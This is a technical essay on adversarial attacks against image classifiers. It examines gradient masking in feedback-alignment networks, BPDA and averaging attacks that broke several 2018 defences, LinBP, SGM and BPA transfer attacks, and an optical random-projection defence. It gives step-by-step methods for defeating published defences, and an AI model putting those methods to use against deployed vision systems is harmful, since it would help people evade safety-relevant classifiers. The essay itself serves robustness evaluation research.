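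Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran the gradient attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. Their attack software, Torchattacks, takes pixel values between 0 and 1, so the largest ε is about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, three times the usual limit for these images.

Two of the attacks were FGSM and PGD. The paper calls another one APGD, for averaged PGD. At each step it computes the gradient k times at the same point and follows the sign of the average:

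$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x J_j(x^t, y)\Big)\Big)$$

The name APGD is confusing because current versions of Torchattacks use it for Auto-PGD, a different attack that adjusts its own step size, and list averaged PGD as EOTPGD. Averaging helps against networks with random components, whose gradient changes each time it is computed. ResNet-20 has no such components at test time, and the feedback matrices stay fixed during an attack, since even brSF redraws its magnitudes only after a weight update. All k gradients should therefore be identical, which makes averaged PGD equivalent to PGD with k times as many gradient computations.

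The last gradient attack comes from TRADES, a method of adversarial training. It is PGD with a different loss, which measures how far the network's output has moved from its output on the clean image. This changes only the vector that enters the backward pass.

All four attacks send an error back through the same matrices, so if those matrices give a bad direction, all four are likely to fail together. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes many poor evaluations to this kind of lack of diversity, since most papers rely only on PGD or weaker versions of it such as FGSM.

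The gradient attacks significantly lowered the accuracy of the backpropagation network and the three sign-rule networks, but did not significantly lower that of the FA and DFA networks at any ε. Among the sign rules, brSF and frSF kept more accuracy than uSF, and Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout attribute this to noisier gradients. The gradient attacks therefore worked better when the feedback carried more of the forward weights, and the order matches the angles of 37, 46 and 90 degrees.

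Because ε stops at 0.1, the attacker can't turn the images grey, and no simple ceiling on worst-case accuracy applies. But the FA result is hard to believe as a measure of robustness. The FA network classified about 70 percent of clean images correctly and had no adversarial training. Even if the attacks had lowered its accuracy by ten points at ε = 0.1, it would still have classified about 60 percent correctly. Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained on adversarial examples specifically to resist them, kept 46 percent at a third of that ε.

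### The step from the first layer to the pixels

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout expected noise to weaken attacks when gradients "are computed using the methods" in their list. This implies that the attacks computed their gradients through the feedback matrices. It matters a great deal which matrix carried the error in the last step, from the first layer to the image.

In an FA network, a feedback matrix at this step would be the idle random matrix of the previous section. With the sign rules, the first layer's feedback matrix is also idle during training, but it holds the signs of the real first-layer weights, so it doesn't need training to align it. The last step then introduces an angular error of 37 or 46 degrees instead of about 90. Much of the difference between the sign rules and FA could come from this layer, in which case the graded comparison is a large jump at the first layer plus smaller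 graded differences among the sign rules.

DFA is harder to work out, because it sends the output error straight to each hidden layer and has no rule for what happens below the first one. *Pass grad_output of the last layer to previous layers*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, describes a version of this problem. The poster wanted each layer to pass the output error down unchanged, but PyTorch requires a layer's input gradient to be the same size as its input.

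A programmer can solve this by giving each layer a random matrix that converts the output error to the right size. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout's description of DFA seems to match this solution. Their update equation needs a matrix Bᵢ with as many rows as layer i has outputs, but the text gives it as many rows as the layer has inputs. That would be correct if each layer computed the error signal for the layer below it. The first layer's matrix would then have 3,072 rows, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, and ten columns, one for each class.

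If the attack used this matrix, its "gradient" was

$$h = B_1 e$$

where e is the vector of ten output errors. Training never used B₁, so h has no systematic relation to the true gradient. It also depends on the image only through those ten numbers. Two photographs of cats with the same class probabilities would receive exactly the same pattern of noise, whatever else was in them. Anyone with the attacked images could check for this by subtracting the originals.

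The matrix size given in a definition doesn't prove which matrix the software used. The attack may instead have used W₁ᵀ for the last step. That step would then be exact, and the only errors would be those in the signal that reached the first layer. The failure of the DFA attack would then be somewhat more surprising, though still possible in a network that DFA trained so poorly.

### Different feedback, different networks

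Each training rule also produced a different network, so when PGD does worse against the FA network than against the backpropagation network, the reason could be the backward path, the function the network learned, or both. The functions probably differ in more than accuracy. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) cites Robertson and Koyejo's finding that FA has qualitatively different implicit biases from backpropagation, meaning it tends to favour different solutions among those that fit the training data.

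Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout explain the pattern partly by a known trade-off in which networks give up accuracy on clean images to gain robustness. The less accurate networks in their table did lose the least accuracy under the gradient attacks. But feedback that resembles the transposed weights both trains a more accurate network and gives the attacker a better gradient, so networks trained with poor feedback would show low clean accuracy and high measured robustness even without a trade-off.

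Changing the optimizer from SGD to Adam raised the DFA network's clean accuracy from 54 to 68 percent, yet the gradient attacks failed in both cases. The feedback rule seems to have mattered more than the accuracy, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only one pair of networks.

A better experiment would keep the network fixed and change only the feedback. BioTorch can convert an existing PyTorch model to any of the five rules, so a tester could take one ResNet-20 trained with backpropagation, make five converted copies with the same forward weights, and run PGD on all six. All six would give the same output for any given image, so any difference in robust accuracy would come from the attack. A second experiment could run PGD on the six separately trained networks through their transposed weights, to show how much the networks themselves differ. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout report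 neither experiment.

### What Square found

Square comes close to that second experiment because it has no backward path and uses only the network's output scores. It changes a square patch at a random position in the image, keeps the change if the scores move toward a wrong answer, and tries another patch. This takes many queries, so Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran it on 500 test images instead of the full set.

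They found that training with the feedback rules did not improve robustness to Square. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that FA and DFA networks are robust. Their accuracy barely changed under PGD but fell under Square.

Every adversarial example that Square finds is also within PGD's limits at the same ε. This holds even if Square limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, because a perturbation of length ε can't change any pixel by more than ε. Square finds helpful changes by trial and error, one patch at a time, while a sound gradient gives PGD that information for all 3,072 values at once. If PGD still does worse than Square, its gradient is probably faulty, so this result is one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

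It is not suspicious for a gradient attack to do worse than a query attack occasionally, as PGD did against SPSA on 0.2 percent of images in tests by Uesato and colleagues. Here, however, the gradient attacks failed against two training rules with both optimisers, while the Square query attack succeeded. We don't yet know how much exact gradients would lower the accuracy of the FA and DFA networks.

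### Few-Pixel and a different kind of robustness

The other query attack, Few-Pixel, gave a result more favourable to feedback training. It changes one to five pixels by any amount. To find these changes it uses differential evolution, which combines candidate changes at random and keeps the ones that work best. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout found that the FA network and the sign-rule networks resisted this attack better than the backpropagation network did. They do not claim the same for DFA.

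Few-Pixel doesn't use gradients, so a bad gradient can't explain this. Low clean accuracy may account for some of the FA result, but the sign-rule networks were within three points of backpropagation on clean images. Chance is another possibility. With 500 images, each measured accuracy is uncertain by about four points either way, and differential evolution is a random search that can miss adversarial examples.

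The difference may also be real but have little to do with robustness to PGD. To first order, PGD's effect on the margin depends on the sum of the absolute gradient values over all pixels, while Few-Pixel's depends on the few largest values. In the worked example from the first section, that sum is 7.84. If the gradient values are Gaussian, the five largest add up to only about 0.18, so changing those five pixels from black to white would lower the margin of 1.5 by at most that much. If instead five pixels had gradients of 0.3 each and the others shared the rest of the 7.84, PGD would be just as effective, but changing those five pixels could reduce the margin to zero.

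Feedback training could therefore make a network less dependent on individual pixels without making it harder to fool with small changes across the whole image. The sign-rule networks fit this description. They resisted Few-Pixel better than the backpropagation network, but they lost accuracy under the gradient attacks and were no more robust to Square.

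## Non-differentiable defences attacked through a replaced backward pass

In the feedback-alignment experiments, attackers could have computed the exact gradient but apparently used something worse. In 2018, by contrast, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked defences whose exact gradients were missing or useless. Several of their attacks worked only because they used a substitute in the backward pass.

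In their talk slides, Athalye and colleagues count thirteen defence papers at that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They examined nine, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attackers could not reduce their accuracy below the claimed level.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of masked gradient. A gradient is shattered if the defence contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable, so that the gradient is missing or wrong. It is stochastic if the defence makes random choices at test time, because a gradient computed for one set of choices may not apply to the next. It vanishes or explodes if the defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input, because the loop then behaves like an extremely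 deep network.

| Defence | What it does | Masked gradient | What the attack used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress or rebuild the image | Shattered | BPDA, averaging | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance to neighbouring ones | Shattered | High-confidence examples made on the undefended classifier | 5% |
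| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | Averaging | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | Averaging | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward the training data | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for a similar one from a generator network | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |

The tests of the input transformations and of Defense-GAN limited the image's root-mean-square change. All the other tests let each pixel change by up to 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale. "Averaging" means expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws of the defence. The designers of random resizing had called a thorough attack of this kind "computationally impossible".

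Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, because the defence works imperfectly. They found adversarial examples among the images that its generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice, the defence searches for the nearest generated image by gradient descent and often misses it, which spoils the attack. BPDA succeeded on only 45 percent of the images against the actual defence.

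### BPDA on thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, wanted to make networks less linear, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on linearity. Their defence replaces the brightness x of each pixel, in each colour, with l entries:

$$\tau(x)_k = 1 \ \text{ if } x > k/l, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the derivative there is zero. At a threshold such as 0.7, the code jumps and has no derivative. Backpropagation works normally from the loss down to the encoding, but the last step, from the encoding to the pixels, gives no useful gradient.

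Buckman and colleagues knew this and built their own attack, LS-PGA, to search over the discrete codes. They also used it for adversarial training. They reported that their defence raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50 percent to 79.16 percent.

To apply BPDA, one needs a function that resembles τ and has a usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues chose a ramp:

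$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

At 0.66, its ten entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each entry up to a whole number recovers the real code. The paper prints this as rounding down, which would give ten zeros. One iteration of the attack then goes as follows.

1. Encode the current image with the real τ, run the real network and compute the loss.
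2. Carry the error back through the transposed weights as far as the encoding. This part is exact, and gives one number for each level of each pixel.
3. Cross the encoding with the derivative of the ramp, which is 1 for every level that is on and 0 for the others. The gradient for a pixel is therefore the sum of the numbers for its "on" levels.
4. Move every pixel a small step along the sign of its gradient, pull it back within ε if necessary, and start again.

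The third step is quite crude. With ε = 0.031, a pixel at 0.66 can't reach any threshold, but it gets a gradient anyway. A pixel at 0.68 can only switch on the seventh level, which the sum leaves out. The gradient's sign will still often be right if a pixel's levels mostly push the loss the same way, which seems plausible because they all record that pixel's brightness. The forward pass is also unchanged, so whenever a pixel crosses a threshold, the next gradient reflects it. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because no single step is quite correct. They used between 100 and 10,000 iterations across all the defences.

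Without adversarial training, the encoded network kept 50 percent accuracy under LS-PGA at ε = 0.031. BPDA with the substitute reduced this to zero, and to 1 percent at half that ε. With adversarial training, accuracy was 80 percent under LS-PGA and 30 percent under BPDA. Adversarial training without any encoding keeps about 47 percent at the same ε, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack. A poor attack path can therefore weaken adversarial training and also make the evaluation overstate robustness.

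The original evaluation already showed one of the five warning signs, a transfer attack that was stronger than the white-box attack. Examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67 percent, while the white-box attack left it at 80 percent.

The attack is more effective when the ramp appears only in the backward pass. If the attacker also uses it in the forward pass, the gradient is exact, but for a different network, whose classifier receives inputs like 0.56 that it was not trained on. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

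### The identity as a stand-in

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) processed each image before classifying it. They tried JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and two methods that rebuild the image, one after dropping random pixels and the other from patches of clean images. They attributed the strength of the two rebuilding methods to their "non-differentiable nature" and their randomness.

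A defence of this kind has the form f(g(x)), where f is an ordinary classifier and g the processing. Because g is supposed to leave the picture recognisable, g(x) is close to x, and the simplest stand-in for g is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. In practice the attacker runs the image through g, computes the exact gradient of the classifier at the processed image, and applies it to the original:

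$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

For the random transformations, the attackers average the gradient over several draws. The strongest defence had kept more than 60 percent accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to zero, even at the smallest perturbation that Guo, Rana and colleagues had considered. In every case, the attackers could also choose which wrong label the model gave.

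### What a substitute has to approximate

On the backward pass, these attacks use the derivative of a function that resembles the layer it replaces. A random feedback matrix has no such resemblance to the layer, and a small example shows the difference.

Let a layer q round each of two pixels to the nearest tenth, and let the classification margin be 2q₁ − q₂ − 0.35, so that the weights are w = (2, −1). The image is x = (0.46, 0.53), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5) and has a margin of 0.15. The exact gradient is zero, because tiny changes don't affect the rounding. The attacker has ε = 0.1 and steps against the sign of a substitute gradient, computed either with the identity or with a matrix B that has the rows (−0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.9):

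$$\text{identity:}\quad w = (2, -1)\ \Rightarrow\ x' = (0.36,\ 0.63)\ \Rightarrow\ q = (0.4,\ 0.6),\ \text{margin } -0.15$$

$$\text{random:}\quad Bw = (-1.4, -0.3)\ \Rightarrow\ x' = (0.56,\ 0.63)\ \Rightarrow\ q = (0.6,\ 0.6),\ \text{margin } 0.25$$

Using the identity as the backward pass flips the label, while using the random matrix makes the network more confident. A different random matrix could have done better, since with two pixels a quarter of them get both signs right. Averaged over all random matrices, however, the change in the margin is zero, and with 784 pixels there is almost no chance of drawing a matrix that gets every sign right.

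The identity succeeds here even though the exact derivative of q is zero, because that derivative describes an infinitely small change and the attacker makes a change of size ε. Suppose that the rounding boundaries lie a distance Δ apart and that a pixel is equally likely to be anywhere between two of them. A shift of δ, smaller than Δ, then carries the pixel across a boundary with probability δ/Δ, and crossing it changes the output by Δ. Each pixel's output therefore changes by either 0 or Δ, but the average change over many pixels is about δ, the same as under the identity.

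A good substitute approximates how the layer's output changes over the distances that the attacker can move. A feedback matrix is chosen instead to deliver a usable teaching signal, and the forward weights adapt to it during training. Where they adapt well, their transpose comes to resemble the matrix, which would then be a fair substitute. The sign-concordant matrices of Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout would also be fair substitutes, because they copy the signs of the forward weights from the start. Training doesn't use an idle matrix between the first layer and the pixels, so the forward weights don't adapt to resemble it. An attacker also has to know roughly what a layer does to imitate it, so a good substitute is harder to build when the layer is secret.

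The condition g(x) ≈ x, which Athalye and colleagues give for using the identity, is a little too weak on its own. Using the identity also requires g(x + δ) − g(x) to be close to δ. A perfect purifier, which removes whatever perturbation the attacker added, closely resembles the identity because its output is always within ε of its input. But no perturbation gets through it, so a gradient computed as if all of it did would be misleading.

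Real purifiers fall between JPEG compression and this ideal. The strongest current ones use diffusion models, generative networks that add noise to the image and then remove it step by step. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that the usual BPDA attack treats this process as the identity because computing its full gradient takes too much time and memory. The attack therefore does not account for which perturbations survive purification.

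Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, rate BPDA with the identity as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. Their attack differentiates through a real diffusion purifier, DDIM, and transfers the resulting images to other defences. With each pixel allowed to change by 4/255, it fooled systems with filtering, compression and diffusion purifiers 80.4 percent of the time on average. Examples made with weaker purifiers as the surrogate transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers, roughly as one would predict if a substitute has to imitate the defence. However, the attacker had a large advantage because all the systems used the same classifier.

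Some defences are still evaluated with the identity as the substitute backward pass. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports better robustness than earlier purifiers under BPDA with 20 steps. Because the gradient is approximate, the paper calls for enough steps to make the attack strong, such as 20 or 200. As with fixed feedback matrices, however, extra steps help little if the substitute gradient has the same error at every step, for example if it keeps pushing the image in directions that the purifier always undoes. This is a practical concern, because *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites re-evaluations that found the original robustness figures for diffusion purification too high.

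BPDA can test whether a defence's robustness depends on gradient masking, and two 2025 papers got different results. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* studies classifiers that run an optimisation loop between the image and the answer, which weakens the gradient in the backward pass. Replacing the loop with the identity in that pass caused a sharp drop in accuracy, showing that the earlier robustness to white-box attacks depended on masking. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* made the same replacement for soft-thresholding, an operation that sets small values to zero and shrinks the rest, and robustness stayed about the same. The exact gradients also agreed with estimates from small changes to the input, so they were probably reliable.

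### Wrong for the surrogate, better for the target

The rounding layer has no usable derivative, so any reasonable substitute improves the attack. More surprisingly, a substitute can also help when the exact gradient is usable, mostly in transfer attacks.

*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) changes how the backward pass treats ReLUs. A ReLU is an activation function that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Its derivative is therefore 1 or 0, and ordinary backpropagation blocks the error at every unit that output zero. Linear backpropagation, or LinBP, leaves the forward pass unchanged but passes the error through all the ReLUs in the later layers as if they weren't there. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) points out that the two passes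 then belong to different functions.

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, iterated attacks fooled five other networks an average of 51.53 percent of the time with the surrogate's exact gradient and 78.38 percent with LinBP. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.05, LinBP raised the success rate from 38.64 to 75.53 percent. As with thermometer encoding, the replacement should be made only in the backward pass. When Guo, Li and Chen removed the ReLUs from both the forward and backward passes without retraining, the one-step attack's success rate on one CIFAR-10 target fell from 39.52 to 28.70 percent, whereas LinBP raised it to 55.64 percent.

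Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, changed the balance between two routes. In a residual network, each block adds the output of a few layers, the residual module, to its own input, which also travels along a skip connection. The gradient through a block is then 1 + f′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and f′ from the module. Their Skip Gradient Method (SGM) shrinks the second part:

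$$\nabla_x J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L}\ \prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Multiplying out the product gives a separate term for each route through the network, and a route through k modules carries a factor γᵏ. At γ = 0.5, a route through three modules keeps an eighth of its gradient, while the route that uses only skip connections keeps all of it. With a perturbation of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, PGD examples from a 201-layer DenseNet fooled Inception V3 36.01 percent of the time with the exact gradient and 65.48 percent with SGM. For examples from an 18-layer ResNet, the rate rose only from 23.23 to 28.92 percent.

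A less exact direction can work better because the surrogate's exact gradient is the best direction against the surrogate, but not necessarily against another network. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) relates the success of a transfer attack to the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the surrogate and the target. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part c that both networks share, because they learned similar things from similar data, and a part s that is specific to the surrogate. The target's gradient is c plus its own specific part t. If c has length 1, s and t each have length 2, and all three are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the two exact gradients is 1/5, or 0.20.

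Now suppose that a changed backward pass halves s and leaves c alone:

$$\cos(c + \tfrac{1}{2}s,\ c + s) = \frac{3}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.95, \qquad \cos(c + \tfrac{1}{2}s,\ c + t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.32$$

The attack loses about 5 percent of its effect on the surrogate and gains 58 percent on the target, by the cosine estimate from the first section. A random matrix would scramble c as well as s, so it could not produce this result.

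It is harder to establish whether LinBP and SGM shrink the peculiar part. Which ReLUs are off for a given image seems peculiar to one network. *RaPA* (2025) gives some indirect support. It reports that adversarial examples depend too heavily on a small subset of the surrogate's parameters, and that randomly removing parameters during the attack improves transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) adds a second factor, the surrogate's smoothness, and conjectures that an attacker has to trade it against gradient similarity.

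When Guo, Li and Chen attacked the surrogate itself with one-step FGSM, they succeeded 66.68 percent of the time with the exact gradient and 92.50 percent with LinBP. This looks more like the rounding layer case than a transfer effect, since units that are off at the original image may switch on during a step of size ε, and the exact gradient doesn't account for them. With 100 small steps, the exact gradient is recomputed as units switch on, and both methods succeed almost every time. Guo, Li and Chen also suggest that LinBP can be regarded as a case of BPDA.

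### How the gains hold up in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, with a 50-layer ResNet as the surrogate and perturbations of up to 16/255. The baseline in the table is MI-FGSM with exact gradients. BPA, from *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023), uses smoother derivatives in the backward pass for ReLU and for max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each patch. The last column averages success rates over the twelve models other than the surrogate.

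| Backward pass | Surrogate itself | VGG-16 (convolutional) | PiT (transformer) | Adversarially trained network | Average of the 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.9% | 57.9% | 22.5% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| SGM | 100.0% | 73.2% | 33.5% | 41.3% | 42.1% |
| LinBP | 100.0% | 87.7% | 22.7% | 41.3% | 42.1% |
| BPA | 96.2% | 96.9% | 50.2% | 43.9% | 64.0% |

BPA is slightly worse than the exact gradient on the surrogate and almost twice as good on the targets, much as in the example with c and s. LinBP helps a great deal against VGG-16, a convolutional network like the surrogate, but hardly at all against PiT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) notes that most of these methods were designed for convolutional networks. *On the Adversarial Transferability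 of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends the idea behind SGM to a broader class of skip connections.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a perturbation limit of 16/255 is large enough to cause errors by degrading the image, whatever the direction of the perturbation. This makes the absolute rates in such tests hard to interpret, but it matters less when comparing backward passes, since all of them had the same limit. In Guo, Li and Chen's ImageNet tests, LinBP also roughly doubled the success rate at about half that limit (ε = 0.03), from 22.18 to 46.24 percent.

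Changing the backward pass barely helps against the adversarially trained network. Even the plain iterated attack without momentum, which transfers worst to ordinary networks, scores 39.7 percent there, so most of the 40-odd percent probably consists of images that the network gets wrong under almost any perturbation. DRA, which retrains the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution, reached 70.8 percent against the same network. This shows that more directions that fool the network exist within the perturbation limit, but the backward pass of an ordinary surrogate doesn't lead to them.

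## An optical layer whose random matrix the attacker does not know

To imitate a layer, an attacker has to know roughly what it does. LightOn, a French company that built optical computing hardware, based a defence on withholding this knowledge. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021), Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues gave an image classifier a layer whose weights even the defender does not know.

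The layer is a device called an optical processing unit, or OPU. A grid of tiny mirrors, each either on or off, writes the input onto a laser beam. The beam passes through a material that scatters light, such as white paint, and a camera records the speckled pattern that comes out. Every camera pixel receives some light from every mirror, in proportions that depend on the random structure of the material. If the vector s holds the mirror settings as ones and zeros, the camera records

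$$m = |Us|^2$$

The entries of U are complex numbers because light waves have both magnitude and phase. The entries follow a Gaussian distribution and don't change from one input to the next. The camera records only intensity, the squared magnitude, so it loses the phase. *Kernel computations from large-scale random features obtained by Optical Processing Units* (2019) describes the process as deterministic and reproducible.

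Cappelli and colleagues used a VGG-16, a convolutional network with three fully connected layers at the top, and put the OPU in place of the middle one. If z stands for the features that the convolutional layers compute from the image, the rest of the network (without biases) is

$$a = W_1 z,\qquad s = \mathrm{step}(a),\qquad m = |Us|^2,\qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_3\, m)$$

In the tests with gradient attacks, s had 512 entries and m had 8,000. The step function turns positive values into 1 and the rest into 0, so it has no useful derivative. An attacker can deal with that through BPDA. The projection does have a derivative,

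$$\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial s_k} = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(\overline{U_{jk}}\,(Us)_j\big)$$

but nobody can compute it without U.

### Training around the layer

The defender also needs a gradient to train the network. W₃ lies above the OPU and trains by ordinary backpropagation. For W₁, Cappelli and colleagues used direct feedback alignment (DFA), which bypasses the OPU by sending the output error e through a fixed random matrix B. Backpropagation then carries the signal Be down through the convolutional layers. DFA can't train convolutional layers directly, so the layer just below the OPU has to be fully connected.

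The main attack, PGD with 50 steps, sends the gradient along the same route around the OPU, through B, and on to the pixels. The backward pass through the layers below the OPU uses the transposed forward weights, so B is the only incorrect part of the gradient computation. The forward weights can adapt to B because, unlike an idle feedback matrix, it is used in training.

To see how, write J for the derivative of m with respect to a, with the step smoothed, and suppose that the network sees the same image twice and makes the same error. With learning rate η, the first update to W₁ changes a by −η|z|²Be and therefore changes m by about −η|z|²JBe. The next update to W₃ is −ηemᵀ, so it gains the term η²|z|²e(JBe)ᵀ. The exact error signal at a is JᵀW₃ᵀe, which then gains

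$$\eta^2 |z|^2 |e|^2\, J^T J B e$$

The dot product of this term with Be is never negative, so training pushes the exact signal toward the one the attacker can compute, even though neither the attacker nor the defender knows J.

Cappelli and colleagues also tried BPDA, with the hyperbolic tangent in place of the step function and a second random matrix R in place of U. R has the same distribution as U but isn't used in training, so training doesn't move W₃ toward it. As one would expect, this attack did no better than the one through B.

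Under these attacks, the network with the OPU kept between 20 and 40 percentage points more accuracy than an ordinary VGG-16. At the largest perturbations, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero, while the defended network still did better than guessing. But the attacker used exact gradients against the ordinary network and a substitute for them against the defended one, so the gain combines any difference in robustness with a difference in attack quality.

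### Query attacks and transfer

Query attacks don't need U, so keeping U secret can't explain resistance to them. Cappelli and colleagues ran three such attacks, with 15,000 queries per image and ε = 8/256 on the 0-to-1 scale. NES estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the image many times and weighting each noise pattern by the resulting loss. The bandits attack improves on NES by assuming that neighbouring pixels, and successive steps, have similar gradients. The parsimonious attack searches over combinations of changes to blocks of pixels, without estimating a gradient.

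| Attack | Change in success rate, CIFAR-10 | Change in success rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| NES | Down 5 points | Down about 1 point |
| Bandits | Down 10 points | Down about 1 point |
| Parsimonious | From 100% to 70% | From 100% to 76% |

The strongest of these attacks left 30 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. However, this is only an upper bound on worst-case robustness, and the step function makes it a loose one. A small change to the image may flip none of the layer's bits, which leaves the scores unchanged and gives a query attack no information about which change to try next. Cappelli and colleagues agree that the binary layer makes the loss harder to search even for an attacker without gradients.

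Their ablations, which remove parts of the defence, are consistent with this. Training with DFA gave no protection against the gradient-estimating attacks. Adding either the binary layer or the random projection alone lowered attack success by about 5 points, and adding both lowered it by 20. Against the parsimonious attack, the projection alone did almost nothing, the binary layer alone lowered success by 20 points, and the two together lowered it by 40.

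If the parsimonious attack did better than PGD at the same ε, that would be a warning sign of gradient masking, but the published results don't allow a direct comparison. PGD ran against a real OPU with 512 inputs, on all test images and with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, while the query attacks ran against a simulated OPU with 2,000 inputs, on correctly classified images only and with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

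A simulated OPU keeps U in the computer's memory. The researchers could therefore easily have run PGD with the real U and a smooth function in place of the step, but they don't report doing so.

The transfer tests used images made by running PGD on an ordinary VGG-16 to attack other networks. The defended network kept 15 to 45 points more accuracy than a second ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and 3 to 10 points more on CIFAR-100. In the ablation, a VGG-16 trained with DFA but without an optical layer resisted transfer better than the full defence did, so the random projection made the network more vulnerable to these attacks.

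Cappelli and colleagues conclude that DFA builds robust features. But the comparison also favours DFA because the surrogate and the undefended target had the same architecture and training rule, which is nearly ideal for transfer. A DFA network has learned different features, so adversarial examples made on a backpropagation network should transfer to it less well whether or not it is robust. Cappelli and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that DFA finds a different optimum. Using a second DFA network as the surrogate would help separate robustness from poor transfer. An exact-gradient attack on the DFA network without the OPU would too, since that network is an ordinary VGG-16 with nothing hidden from the attacker.

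### Adding the layer to networks that are already robust

*ROPUST* (2021) reports that the optical defence alone protects less well than adversarial training, and combines the two. Cappelli, Launay and colleagues took nine robust pretrained models from RobustBench, a public collection and leaderboard, and froze their convolutional layers. They replaced the classifier with a fully connected layer, a step function, an OPU and a final layer. Training the new part on unattacked CIFAR-10 images took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, and only one of the nine models became noticeably less accurate on unattacked images.

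All nine models scored higher than before under AutoAttack's four attacks. APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size, and APGD-T is the same attack with a different loss and a target label. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square is a query attack. The models also scored higher when the attacker made the adversarial examples on the original model and transferred them.

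Cappelli and colleagues did not use DFA for their gradient attacks, citing Akrout's finding that such attacks are ineffective. They instead used BPDA with a fixed random matrix R, which they compare to feedback alignment. This may well have made the attacks weaker, because training aligns the network with the DFA feedback matrix B but not with R.

They ran an ablation in simulation on one of the nine models. Accuracy under APGD dropped sharply when they gave the attacker the real U, and it also dropped when they trained the module with backpropagation instead of DFA. Removing the step function or the squaring made no difference.

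The result was different for Square, the only one of the four attacks that didn't depend on the wrong matrix. No component of the defence, including the secrecy of U, affected robustness to it. Retraining the original model's ordinary classifier on clean images gave the same improvement as the whole optical module, so the optical layer itself brought no measurable benefit against this attack. Cappelli and colleagues call this result a mystery and leave it unexplained.

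### Is this a white-box attack?

Both papers call their gradient attacks white-box and define a white-box attacker as one with access to the model's parameters. But the attacker does not have access to any of the parameters in U, which number about four million in these networks.

Small secrets, such as the key of a cipher, are an accepted exception. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep one if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to the network's output, which the attacker can find by subtraction.

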